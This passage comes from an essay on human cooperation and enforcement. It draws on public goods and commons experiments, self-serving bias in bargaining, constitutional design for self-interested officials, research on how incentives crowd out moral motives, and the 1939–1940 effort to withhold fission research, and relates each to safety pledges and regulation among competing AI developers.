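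If one player gives nothing and the other three give everything, one punishment point from each of the three cuts the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 available for cooperating. But a selfish player wouldn't spend even one token on punishment in the last round, because there is nothing left to gain. If all the players are selfish and know this, nobody expects punishment in the last round or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one. Standard theory therefore predicts that nobody will give or punish.

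The students did both. In a 1999 working-paper version, Fehr and Gächter report these average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New group every round** | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Same group throughout** | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the top row, players had almost no chance of meeting the same group again, so they could not expect to profit from punishing anyone. They still paid to punish, and punished more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the group's average. In the fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two-thirds of that round's income.

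This experiment put the same people under a new rule, which helps separate bad motives from a bad situation. In one fixed group, all four players gave nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it, though their characters had not changed in between. But the new rule worked only because some players cared enough, or were angry enough, to enforce it at their own expense, which purely selfish players would not have done.

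### Covenants with and without a sword

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), using a game about overusing a shared resource such as a fishery. Ostrom later summarised the results of this line of experiments in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998).

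In the main version of the game, eight players each have 25 tokens per round. A token in a safe investment earns 5 cents. A token in the common pool earns 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token in the pool, so putting in more lowers the return for everyone.

The group does best with 36 tokens in the pool. Each token then earns 14 cents, 9 more than in the safe investment, for a total gain of 324 cents. But if seven players put in 8 tokens each, or 56 in total, the eighth player gains *x*(4 − *x*/4) cents over the safe investment by adding *x* tokens, which is highest when *x* is 8. If everyone reasons this way, the pool holds 64 tokens, each token earns 7 cents, and the group gains 128 cents, or 40% of the maximum. At 72 tokens, the pool pays no more than the safe investment.

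Ostrom reports how much of the maximum gain the groups achieved under different rules:

| | Share of the maximum | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no penalties | −3% | −3% |
| Penalties alone | 39% | No improvement left |
| Talk before each round, no penalties | 62% | 62% |
| One conversation, then penalties | 85% | 69% |
| Penalties the group chose | 93% | 90% |

Without talk or penalties, players earned less than theory predicts for selfish players. They put so much into the pool that they would have earned slightly more by putting nothing in, so they showed poor judgement as well as a lack of restraint. Many seem to have followed crude rules of thumb, such as investing more whenever the pool had paid over 5 cents in the previous round.

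In the talking experiments, players met face to face before each round, agreed on a plan, and then decided in private at their terminals. Afterwards they learned the total in the pool but not how much each player had put in. Talking raised the group's gain from −3% to 62% of the maximum, although standard theory predicted no effect because nobody could enforce the agreement. Players broke their word 13% of the time, and when they did, the others made angry speeches to the whole room. A complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the unidentified player return to the agreement.

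Hobbes was therefore wrong that promises without force have no strength, at least in groups of eight. More surprisingly, penalties worked badly without promises. Players who could fine each other but not talk reached 39% of the maximum, about what selfish players would have achieved without penalties, and the fees and fines used up the improvement. Some fines were also misdirected, because a few players who had been fined took revenge on people who had put in less than the others, suspecting them of having imposed the fine.

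The experimenters invited experienced players back and let them decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much to invest. Four of the six groups adopted fines, which ranged from 10 cents to a dollar, and then broke their agreements only 4% of the time. The two groups without fines reached 56% of the maximum and had a defection rate of 42%.

This experiment is weak evidence that penalties work best when people choose them, though that may be true. There were only six groups, and each chose whether to adopt fines, so the four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. A stronger test would impose one group's chosen fines on another group and compare the two.

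*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a later test in which talk and informal agreements worked well, but punishment between players did not increase cooperation or the yield from the shared resource, whether or not the players could also talk. Ostrom's results were more favourable to penalties, since one conversation followed by penalties did better than repeated conversations alone. The later test also seems to conflict with Fehr and Gächter's results, but in their game each token given always brings the same return, whereas the return from a shared resource changes with how much it is used.

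That difference probably matters because it affects how easily players can see what they ought to do. In the public goods game, the cooperative choice is obviously to give everything. In the commons game, players have to work out that the best total is 36 tokens and then divide it among eight people, which doesn't give a whole number. A player who is fined learns that somebody is annoyed, but players who talk can agree on what the standard is. AI developers' situation is closer to the commons game, since they disagree about how much care is enough.

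### What happens when temptation grows

The same research included a version with 10 tokens per player instead of 25. Eight players could still ruin the pool, because their combined 80 tokens is more than 72. But when they could talk repeatedly, they obtained close to 100% of the maximum and broke their agreements in 19 of 368 decisions, or 5%. With 25 tokens each, the figures were 62% and 13%.

Promises weakened when players had more capacity to exploit one another's restraint. The temptation in a real race is far larger than in either game, so comparing the two games is more useful for judging pledges than either result alone. The comparison also suggests that a limit on capacity could make voluntary promises easier to keep, even if the limit is too loose to prevent harm by itself.

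Ostrom adds that the players responded to a breach by scolding and fining, and then went on cooperating, whereas many game-theoretic models assume they would give up on cooperation for good. For fallible actors this is a better policy than permanent retaliation, which would let one mistake end an agreement.

### Moving to a group that can punish

The experimenter set most of the rules in these experiments, but Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let participants choose. At the start of each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members could not. They then played a public goods game with the others in their group.

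At first, only about a third chose the group with sanctions. Contributions rose in that group and collapsed in the other, and people could see which group was earning more. By the end, more than 90% had moved to the group with sanctions, where nearly everyone gave almost everything. Many of those who moved had been free riders, but they started contributing as soon as they arrived.

This experiment gives some reason to hope that an industry that resists binding rules at first will accept them later. People didn't have to be public-spirited to move to the regulated group. They only had to notice that it was richer. But they did need to see the unregulated group fail first, and a technology race might not offer any minor failures to learn from.

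The two groups also could not affect each other, so free riders in the group without sanctions could harm only those who had chosen to stay with them. If a reckless AI developer can cause a catastrophe for everyone, joining a well-regulated group does not protect its members from developers outside it, and may even make them lose the race.

### The same facts, seen from two sides

The experiments so far mostly concern motives and rules. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, reviews bargaining experiments on judgement that they ran with several colleagues. They gave pairs of participants the same documents from a real lawsuit in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One participant in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. The pair tried to agree on a payment. If they failed, the award that a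 judge had chosen took effect and both sides paid costs.

Before bargaining, each participant privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. On average, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher than those playing the driver, and put the fair settlement about $17,700 higher. The difference in guesses is hard to explain as bluffing, because misreporting a guess would have reduced a participant's chance of earning the bonus.

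In another experiment, some participants learned which side they were on before reading the documents, and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew beforehand, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who found out afterwards. The bias seems to arise as people read, because someone who already has a side gives more weight to whatever helps it.

Warning people about self-serving bias did little good. They expected their opponents to be biased but didn't apply the warning to themselves. Having them list the weaknesses in their own case helped much more, reducing the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%.

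The result supports the assumption behind Carlsmith's example, in which a country underestimates the risk from its own project by a few points. A country can make this error even if it is honest and well informed. If two developers read the same safety evaluation, each may sincerely conclude from it that the other should slow down. A fine would do little to prevent this or other sincere errors.

The experiments suggest that the conditions for a pause should be set before anyone knows whom they will bind. This is hard once a race has a clear leader, though a rule about a danger several years away may still come early enough. If it is too late, a neutral party could make the judgement. Having developers write the strongest case against their own safety claims would take little effort, but an exercise that works on students settling a lawsuit in an experiment might become a formality in a company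 with a product to release.

### Playing an AI race

Experiments that present the choice as an AI race are still rare. In one by Fernández Domingos and Han, pairs of participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round, without knowing when the race would end. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They became less careful when they fell behind and more careful when they were ahead. Their general attitude to risk mattered less than their position in the race.

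The response to an unsafe opponent resembles the behaviour of the conditional cooperators in Zurich, and the effect of falling behind resembles the laggard's behaviour in Roussel and colleagues' unequal race. The leaders' behaviour is somewhat reassuring, because they often used their advantage to be safer, as leaders do in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

These patterns come from exploratory analyses, meaning the researchers looked for them after designing the experiment to answer other questions. A new experiment is needed to confirm them. But they fit the older findings, and they count against the idea that choosing cautious people to run a race is enough to make it safe, because a cautious person who falls behind may stop being cautious.

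Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation rather than focus only on individual risk. By this account, a rule that keeps rivals close together could leave fewer developers far behind, but could also remove the lead that lets someone at the front slow down.

### Students, firms and states

The participants in these experiments had little to lose. Fischbacher and colleagues paid their students about $21 each, and Fehr and Gächter paid theirs about $32. People who will keep a promise or punish a stranger when it costs them a few dollars might not do so when a company or a country is at stake. But no decision in the laboratory put anyone's life at risk, and the prospect of killing people might restrain a developer who would take an extra token in an experiment.

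Most of these games were also anonymous. Fehr and Gächter deliberately prevented their players from building individual reputations, whereas a company that breaks a public promise may lose staff and customers, which could give it a reason to keep its word. However, their players acted only for themselves. A chief executive answers to investors and a president to voters, and either may leave office before the time comes to keep the promise, leaving the decision to a successor who was not present when it was made face to face.

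The number of players is less of a problem. A race among a handful of leading companies or two great powers is about the size of a laboratory group, and their leaders can meet. But rivals in a race often lack a clear view of the total. Ostrom's players always learned how many tokens were in the pool, so they knew when somebody had cheated even if they didn't know who. If companies train models in secret, an angry speech about cheating may come too late or never.

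Ostrom's field evidence helps with some of these doubts, because the people in it had their livelihoods at stake. Many groups of fishers, farmers and forest users have managed shared resources for long periods under rules they devised and policed themselves. Ostrom cites a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, in which farmers with crude structures of mud, rock and timber grew more than farmers on modern systems run by national agencies. When developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, they removed the legal standing of local rules but often lacked the money and staff to enforce new ones, so anybody could take what they liked.

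These cases show the risk of replacing a working agreement with an outside rule that nobody can enforce, but they are weaker evidence that AI companies could govern themselves. Ostrom notes that successful groups tend to admit permanent local residents with a long-term stake in the resource. These members can watch each other, and they'll need each other's help next year. A new AI company can enter the race from anywhere if it has the money, and its investors may care more about the next funding round than about the industry in twenty years.

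Cheats in these experiments also had less to win than cheats in a technology race. In the public goods and commons games, a player who defected gained a few tokens but no lasting power over anyone, and could not become strong enough to escape the fines. Someone who defects in a race for a decisive technology might become that strong, so an agreement that relies on punishing cheats needs to catch them well before they finish.

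## Constitutions designed for knaves, and whether such rules weaken good motives

People who design governments face a similar problem, because an official who gains enough power can permanently escape punishment. One old answer is to assume the worst about officials. In his *Discourses on the First Ten Books of Titus Livius*, written early in the sixteenth century, Niccolò Machiavelli advised anyone founding a republic to presuppose that all men are bad.

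Machiavelli didn't think this was literally true. Samuel Bowles points out in *Nicolò Machiavelli and the Origins of Mechanism Design* (2014) that Machiavelli also wrote that men very rarely know how to be entirely bad or entirely good. The assumption was a precaution for lawmakers. It was still a break with Aristotle, who thought a good constitution made citizens good by training their habits. Machiavelli wanted laws under which people would behave well even if they weren't good.

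David Hume gave this advice its best-known form in a 1742 essay, collected in *Political Essays* (1994). He reported a maxim among political writers that anyone designing a system of government should suppose every man a knave who pursues only his private interest. Otherwise, Hume argued, only the goodwill of rulers protects people's liberty, which he considered no security at all.

He then admitted that it seemed strange for a maxim to be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He explained this by saying that people are more honest in private life than in public life. Concern for their honour usually restrains them, but much less so in a large group, because someone who acts shamefully for a party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore its opponents.

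Andrew Farrant and Maria Pia Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One*, restate this in economic terms. When one member of a group cheats, the whole group shares the damage to its reputation. Suppose that cheating gains someone 5 units and does 20 units of damage to reputation. A person acting alone loses 15 overall. In a party of ten that shares the damage equally, the cheat bears only 2 and gains 3 overall.

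Hume's maxim is partly about how situations affect conduct, since it allows the same person to be honest at home and a knave in parliament. It could apply equally well to an engineer who skips a safety test to beat a competitor and is thanked by colleagues and blamed only by strangers.

### Setting ambition against ambition

In February 1788, James Madison used similar reasoning in *The Federalist 51* to defend the proposed Constitution of the United States. The Constitution divides power among a legislature, an executive and courts. Madison thought that writing this division down would not preserve it, because one branch could gradually take over the others' powers.

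Each branch therefore needs to be able to act independently, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the other branches. They also shouldn't control each other's pay, because a judge whose salary depends on the legislature isn't really independent of it.

Independence allows officials to resist encroachment by another branch but doesn't give them a reason to. Madison's solution was to tie each official's personal interest to the powers of the office. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. If the legislature tries to take over some of the president's powers, a president who gives in becomes less important. Vanity can therefore motivate even an unprincipled president to use the constitutional means of fighting back.

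He expected the legislature to dominate any republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers elected by different methods. He thought the executive needed strengthening but doubted that an absolute veto was the right way to do it, because a president might not be firm enough to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The federal system adds another check, since the states and the national government watch each other and each is also divided internally.

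Madison remarked that angels would need no government, but his design doesn't require officials to be bad, only to care about their own position. It can also work when everyone is sincere, because a president who honestly believes the legislature is wrong will defend the office as hard as a vain president would. Madison relaxed the rule about appointments for judges because finding qualified people mattered more, and because judges with permanent tenure soon stop feeling dependent on whoever chose them.

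Hume's remark about parties raises a problem for this design. If the president and most of the legislature belong to the same party, a legislator may gain more by helping the party than by defending the legislature.

Rivalry alone is also not enough for Madison's design to work. Competitors in a technology race have opposing ambitions, but each usually gains by going faster, so their rivalry tends to speed up the race. The design needs somebody who gains by stopping someone else, such as an inspector whose career benefits from finding violations.

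### Planning for the worst case

In the 1980s, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that a constitution should be able to withstand officials who fully exploit their power, even if few officials would. One reason is that harm can grow faster than the number of bad actors. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001), which criticises Brennan and Buchanan's approach, calls this premise the convexity assumption.

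Suppose the harm a government's officials do is the square of the number of knaves among them, perhaps because knaves cover for each other. If there are always two knaves, the harm is always four. If there are none half the time and four the other half, the average number of knaves is still two, but the average harm is eight. Someone who plans for a government with the average number of knaves will underestimate the average harm by half.

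Brennan and Buchanan also expected power to attract people who would misuse it. They compared political office to an auctioned monopoly, where the firm that plans to exploit customers most can afford the highest bid. Likewise, an office with few limits is worth most to someone who intends to use all of its power. Something similar may happen in technology races, since those who most want the power that winning brings have the most reason to enter.

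These are good reasons to give bad cases extra weight, but not to ignore every other case. In the example, a designer should plan for an average harm of 8. Strict worst-case planning would prepare for ten knaves and a harm of 100, however burdensome the precautions. Farrant and Paganelli recount that when Buchanan asked the economist Richard Musgrave whether he would muzzle a pet tiger in case it bit somebody, Musgrave replied that he might want the tiger to eat the grass, which a muzzle would prevent.

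Brennan and Buchanan compared constitutional rules to railings on a cliff, which are worth having even if most children would never fall. Farrant and Paganelli's own objection is that a constitution, unlike a railing, works only if people enforce it. Buchanan assumed that officials were knaves, yet he seems to have relied on public-spirited people to write and enforce the rules.

Hume avoided this problem, in their view, because the British constitution he admired had no single author. It came out of centuries of bargaining between rival groups. Self-interest also kept it going. The House of Commons could have taken all power, but individual members sided with the Crown in return for rewards. Hume thought some corruption of this kind was necessary to preserve the balance.

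His answer is consistent but not much help with a new technology. Lawmakers can't wait centuries for good rules to emerge, and a legislator who sells votes to the Crown might also sell them to the industry the rules are meant to restrain.

### Knaves and honest mistakes

Penalties do little to prevent honest error, so rules need other safeguards against it. Suppose a conscientious inspector misses one dangerous fault in ten. A second inspector who is equally good and works independently would reduce the misses to one in a hundred. The improvement will be smaller if both use the same flawed test, or if each relaxes because the other is checking.

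Review and reversibility both help because they work even when nobody has done wrong. A temporary licence lets a regulator correct a mistaken approval, and an expiry date on a ban lets a legislature correct a mistaken prohibition. But if a mistake would be irreversible, as with the release of a dangerous pathogen, the review has to happen beforehand.

Penalties can make honest errors more dangerous by giving people a reason to hide them. To encourage reporting, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, usually spares pilots a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional violations. Deliberate violations don't qualify, because knaves could otherwise break rules on purpose and escape the penalty by reporting themselves.

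Madison's design partly addresses both problems. A second chamber may catch a mistake that the first one missed, and a rival has a motive to look for errors that the people who made them can't see, including those caused by self-serving bias.

### The day-care study

The main objection to designing rules for knaves is that such rules may create more of them. Economists use the term "crowding out" for cases where penalties, payments or signs of distrust weaken good motives. The best-known evidence is a field study, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000).

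Researchers studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six centres, chosen at random, began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being ten or more minutes late. After twelve weeks, they dropped the fine without explanation. The other four centres never introduced a fine.

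This table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week, calculated from the published counts.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | Early weeks of the fine (5–8) | Later weeks of the fine (9–16) | After the fine (17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

In the first week of the fine, late pickups at the six centres fell from 47 to 39. They then rose for several weeks until they had more than doubled, and they stayed high after the fine ended.

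The popular explanation is that the fine turned a favour from the teacher into a service that parents could buy. The fine was also cheap. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, and a babysitter would have charged 7.5 to 10 shekels for that time. Once parents saw lateness as something they could buy, they apparently kept coming late when the price fell to zero.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which the parents were selfish all along. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling their child. The fine led them to believe that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced, and they still believed this after it ended. The small dip followed by a gradual rise fits this explanation well, since parents may have been testing how much the centres would tolerate.

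Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation, so their study is good evidence that a small penalty can backfire, but weaker evidence that penalties destroy a sense of duty. The two explanations call for different remedies. The centres needed to make clear that lateness was wrong if parents had stopped feeling guilty, but needed a penalty that rose with repeated lateness if parents had stopped fearing a worse consequence.

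Another of their experiments is harder to explain by fear. Participants received a flat fee to answer 50 IQ-test questions, and those who could also earn 0.1 shekels per correct answer did worse than those offered no bonus. Larger bonuses did not have this effect, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would also have reduced lateness. A developer that can pay a fine out of a day's revenue is in much the same position as the parents.

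### Why incentives can displace moral motives

Damage to good motives would matter less if penalties could deter every offence. Bowles explains that they can't, because whoever designs the rules would need information that people keep private and the power to impose unlimited penalties. Nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, so no fine could match the harm from a technology that kills millions of people.

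Bowles and Hwang (2008), in *Social preferences and public economics*, argue that Hume and the economists who followed him recognised moral motives but tacitly assumed that government rewards and penalties would not change them.

Rules designed for knaves can weaken good motives in several ways. People may take an incentive as a sign that they should calculate their own gain rather than do the right thing. An incentive also reveals what the person imposing it thinks of them, and they may respond to distrust by becoming less trustworthy. A good deed is weaker evidence of someone's character if they might have done it for money. People who live under incentives for a long time may also become more self-interested.

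Bowles and Hwang represent these effects with one number, *λ*. The effect of an incentive on behaviour is proportional to 1 + *λ*. If *λ* is 0, the incentive doesn't change moral motives. If it is −0.5, the incentive has half the effect it would otherwise have. Below −1, the incentive backfires, as it did in Haifa.

A planner who has to reach a fixed target, such as getting a certain share of the population to train in first aid, needs larger incentives when there is crowding out, not smaller ones. The necessary incentive is the ordinary one divided by 1 + *λ*. If *λ* is −0.5, it doubles, and if *λ* is −0.9, it has to be ten times as large. At −1 or below, no incentive of this kind will work, and the planner should give up on it.

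If the planner wants to maximise everyone's welfare, the effect of crowding out on the best incentive depends on how much additional contributions are worth. When each contribution adds the same benefit, crowding out makes the best incentive smaller. When the earliest contributions matter most, crowding out can make it larger, because people are contributing so little. In one of Bowles and Hwang's simulations, changing *λ* from 0 (no crowding out) to −0.9 raises the best subsidy from 0.67 to 0.77, even though each person's contribution falls from 0.215 to 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1.

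A safety standard that society must meet is more like the fixed target, so evidence of mild crowding out would be a reason for heavier penalties. In the model, a penalty can also reduce violations while weakening people's consciences. This happens whenever *λ* is between −1 and 0, and the weakening might be visible only where nobody is enforcing the rule.

### Rules that begin with trust

Bruno Frey's *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) applies the objection to whole constitutions. Frey accepts that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation but argues that it should also convey trust in citizens and politicians, because laws that show distrust may destroy people's goodwill towards the state.

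Frey and colleagues support this with data on tax evasion in Switzerland's 26 cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. After adjusting for income, tax rates and other factors, they found that the share of income people concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the national average in cantons with the most direct democracy and about 4 points above it in cantons that left most decisions to representatives. They found no statistically significant effect from the size of the fine or the chance of an audit.

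These results are suggestive, but civic-minded people may be more likely to demand referendums. Frey and colleagues also contrast tax systems based on trust, in Switzerland and the United States, with systems based on distrust in Germany, France and Italy, where evasion was higher. But evasion could have caused the distrust, since a government has good reason to distrust citizens who evade taxes. A referendum is also a check on politicians, so the Swiss evidence favours trusting citizens more than it favours trusting the people in power.

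The philosopher Philip Pettit wants rules to be designed first for people who are inclined to comply, with harsher measures in reserve for those who are not. Jordi Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design which Promote Compliance*, explains why. Most library readers never consider stealing a book, and a conspicuous penalty may give them the idea. An employee who watches the clock for fear of punishment will also learn when nobody is checking. New penalties can lead people to think that others are cheating, and an employer who treats everyone as a suspect may put off honest applicants.

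Pettit would therefore start with screening. In a lawsuit, either side can object to a juror who has an interest in the outcome. The objection doesn't accuse the juror of dishonesty, and excluding the juror means nobody has to watch for it. A developer could likewise keep anyone who stands to profit from a launch off the panel that decides whether it is safe. This would also guard against unintentional bias.

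Pettit would next use sanctions that don't imply that the people subject to them are wicked, and keep tougher ones for those who go on breaking the rules. He draws on Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's "enforcement pyramid", in which a regulator starts with persuasion and may end by withdrawing a company's licence, but tries everything at one level before moving up to the next.

This seems sensible for tax returns, where small offences alert the authorities, who can correct them. It is much less suitable when the first offence could be a catastrophe. A regulator then needs the power to go straight to the top of the pyramid, though it can still be polite to companies that have done nothing wrong.

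### How much demoralisation would be too much

Robert Goodin (2000), in *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*, accepts that Hume is right if good people stay good whatever the rules, because enforcement can then only increase the number of people who keep their contracts. He then uses a deliberately simple model to ask how much enforcement would have to demoralise people before they would do better to trust each other.

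Whether enforcement increases compliance depends on how many people it deters and how many honest people it demoralises. As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose 80% of people keep their word without enforcement, and enforcement deters half of the rest from breaking theirs. If it also demoralises a quarter of the honest people, so that they behave like the others, 60% of the population is still honest. Half of the remaining 40% comply out of fear, so total compliance is 80%, the same as with no enforcement. With these numbers, enforcement increases compliance only if it demoralises fewer than a quarter of the honest people.

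In general, if a share *h* of people is honest and enforcement deters a share *q* of everyone else, a rule can demoralise a share *q*(1 − *h*)/[*h*(1 − *q*)] of the honest people before it does more harm than good. This table shows that break-even share.

| | Deters 10% of the others | Deters 50% | Deters 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% honest** | 11% | 100% | Never harmful |
| **80% honest** | 3% | 25% | Never harmful |
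| **95% honest** | 0.6% | 5% | 47% |

The objection is therefore strongest against weak rules for people who mostly behave well. The fine in Haifa was such a rule. Before it was introduced, parents at the six centres were on time for about 95% of pickups, and it was too small to deter many of the late ones. Strong enforcement can improve behaviour overall even if it greatly weakens good motives, especially where fewer people are honest.

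Even where trust works better than a weak rule, it may not be enough. If five developers are each 95% likely to keep their word, and their decisions are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will break its word. If a single breach could be catastrophic, that risk is a reason to strengthen the rule rather than abolish it.

The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that enforcement makes people more honest. In a model and a laboratory experiment, Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck found that people kept contracts when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was in between. Weak enforcement encouraged trustworthiness, which moderate enforcement undermined, possibly because people choose their partners carefully when the courts are no help, but less carefully when the courts offer some protection, even if cheating is still profitable.

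Frey and Reto Jegen surveyed the research and found convincing evidence that outside incentives can strengthen good motives as well as weaken them. The effect depends largely on whether people see a rule as controlling or supportive, and Frey and colleagues argue that people are more likely to see it as supportive if they had a say in making it. Penalties can also reassure people who will cooperate only if others do, as they probably did in Fehr and Gächter's public goods games.

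A rule can also help by making clear what people owe each other. Bowles and Hwang describe experiments by Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova in which participants faced fines for giving less than a stated amount and rewards for giving more. Raising the stated amount increased what people gave, even though it didn't change what they gained from giving an extra unit. This supports the economist Albert Hirschman's view that a prohibition may work better than a charge of the same size, because it marks the behaviour as wrong.

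Bowles's favourite example is a decree from Athens in 325 BCE, when the city needed to send 289 ships to found a colony in the Adriatic. According to the decree, the colony would secure the grain trade and protect against pirates. The first three commanders to bring a ship to the docks would receive crowns worth 500, 300 and 200 drachmas, announced publicly at a festival. Anyone who thought his share of the burden was unfair could challenge another rich man to take it over. But the decree also set a fine of 10,000 drachmas, 20 times the largest prize, for anyone who failed to do his part.

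Bowles imagines the Athenians rewriting the notice at the Haifa centres. Their version thanks parents for arriving on time, explains why punctuality matters to the children and teachers, and offers prizes and a right of appeal. It also raises the fine to 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the original. If lateness fell, it would be hard to tell whether the parents were responding to the courtesy or to the money.

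## Nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1950: withheld papers, the Acheson–Lilienthal plan and the hydrogen bomb

Somebody could fine the parents in Haifa and the rich men of Athens. But in 1939 nobody could punish a physicist for publishing a discovery that might lead to a bomb, and after 1945 nobody could reliably punish a great power for building one.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in two, which releases energy. Researchers in Germany, Denmark and Sweden discovered fission in the winter of 1938–39. If each fission also releases enough neutrons to cause more fissions, the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb.

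Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and scientific secrecy was alien to them.

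Once fission made the idea realistic, Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", the historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

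On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, to say that he might later send a cable proposing a halt to publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

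The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. After German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, Szilard and Edward Teller again pressed Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi still disliked secrecy but went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

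Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on 31 March to propose that laboratories keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting the plan would work.

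Joliot cabled back that he favoured publishing at once. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he wanted credit for discoveries partly because it would help him raise money for nuclear power. His team also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were behind. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be leaking anyway. Even if every laboratory joined, the French doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries could be kept from the Germans and Soviets.

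On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office.

Poor judgement is part of the explanation. The French thought a bomb was many years away, because they imagined one made of tons of natural uranium and had not considered separating out its rare fissionable isotope, uranium-235. But Fermi and Bohr also thought a bomb was unlikely, and still agreed to wait. Joliot's situation was different, because he had little evidence that others would hold back and expected to lose credit and funding if he waited and they did not. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might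 have made the pact more plausible to him. This was close to a stag hunt, although Joliot would still have worried about leaks even if he had trusted every signatory.

The failure of the plan to withhold papers was also a case of the unilateralist's curse. Fermi deferred to the majority in New York, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but one laboratory elsewhere was enough to defeat the plan.

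### How withholding succeeded in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to organise secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up the chance to make a name for themselves. At one of the committee's meetings, an admiral replied that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

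Szilard first withheld his own February 1940 paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor could probably be built. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement, made with Herbert Anderson, showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The result meant that graphite, a form of carbon, would work as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper at the request, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep the result secret, and he did.

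Later that year, German experimenters wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. According to Weart, German scientists then abandoned carbon for deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. He thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Others, including the historian Mark Walker, have argued that German army scientists knew purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much. If so, withholding the figure mattered less. The secrecy also misled the British, who regarded carbon as an unlikely choice too.

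On 15 June 1940, despite the effort to withhold such papers, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on the production of neptunium. Producing neptunium is the first step in making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. McMillan and Abelson had not seen this connection, so no appeal to conscience could have prevented their mistake.

Gregory Breit, a colleague of Szilard's, had already begun to set up a better safeguard. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send papers on fission to a committee before publishing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

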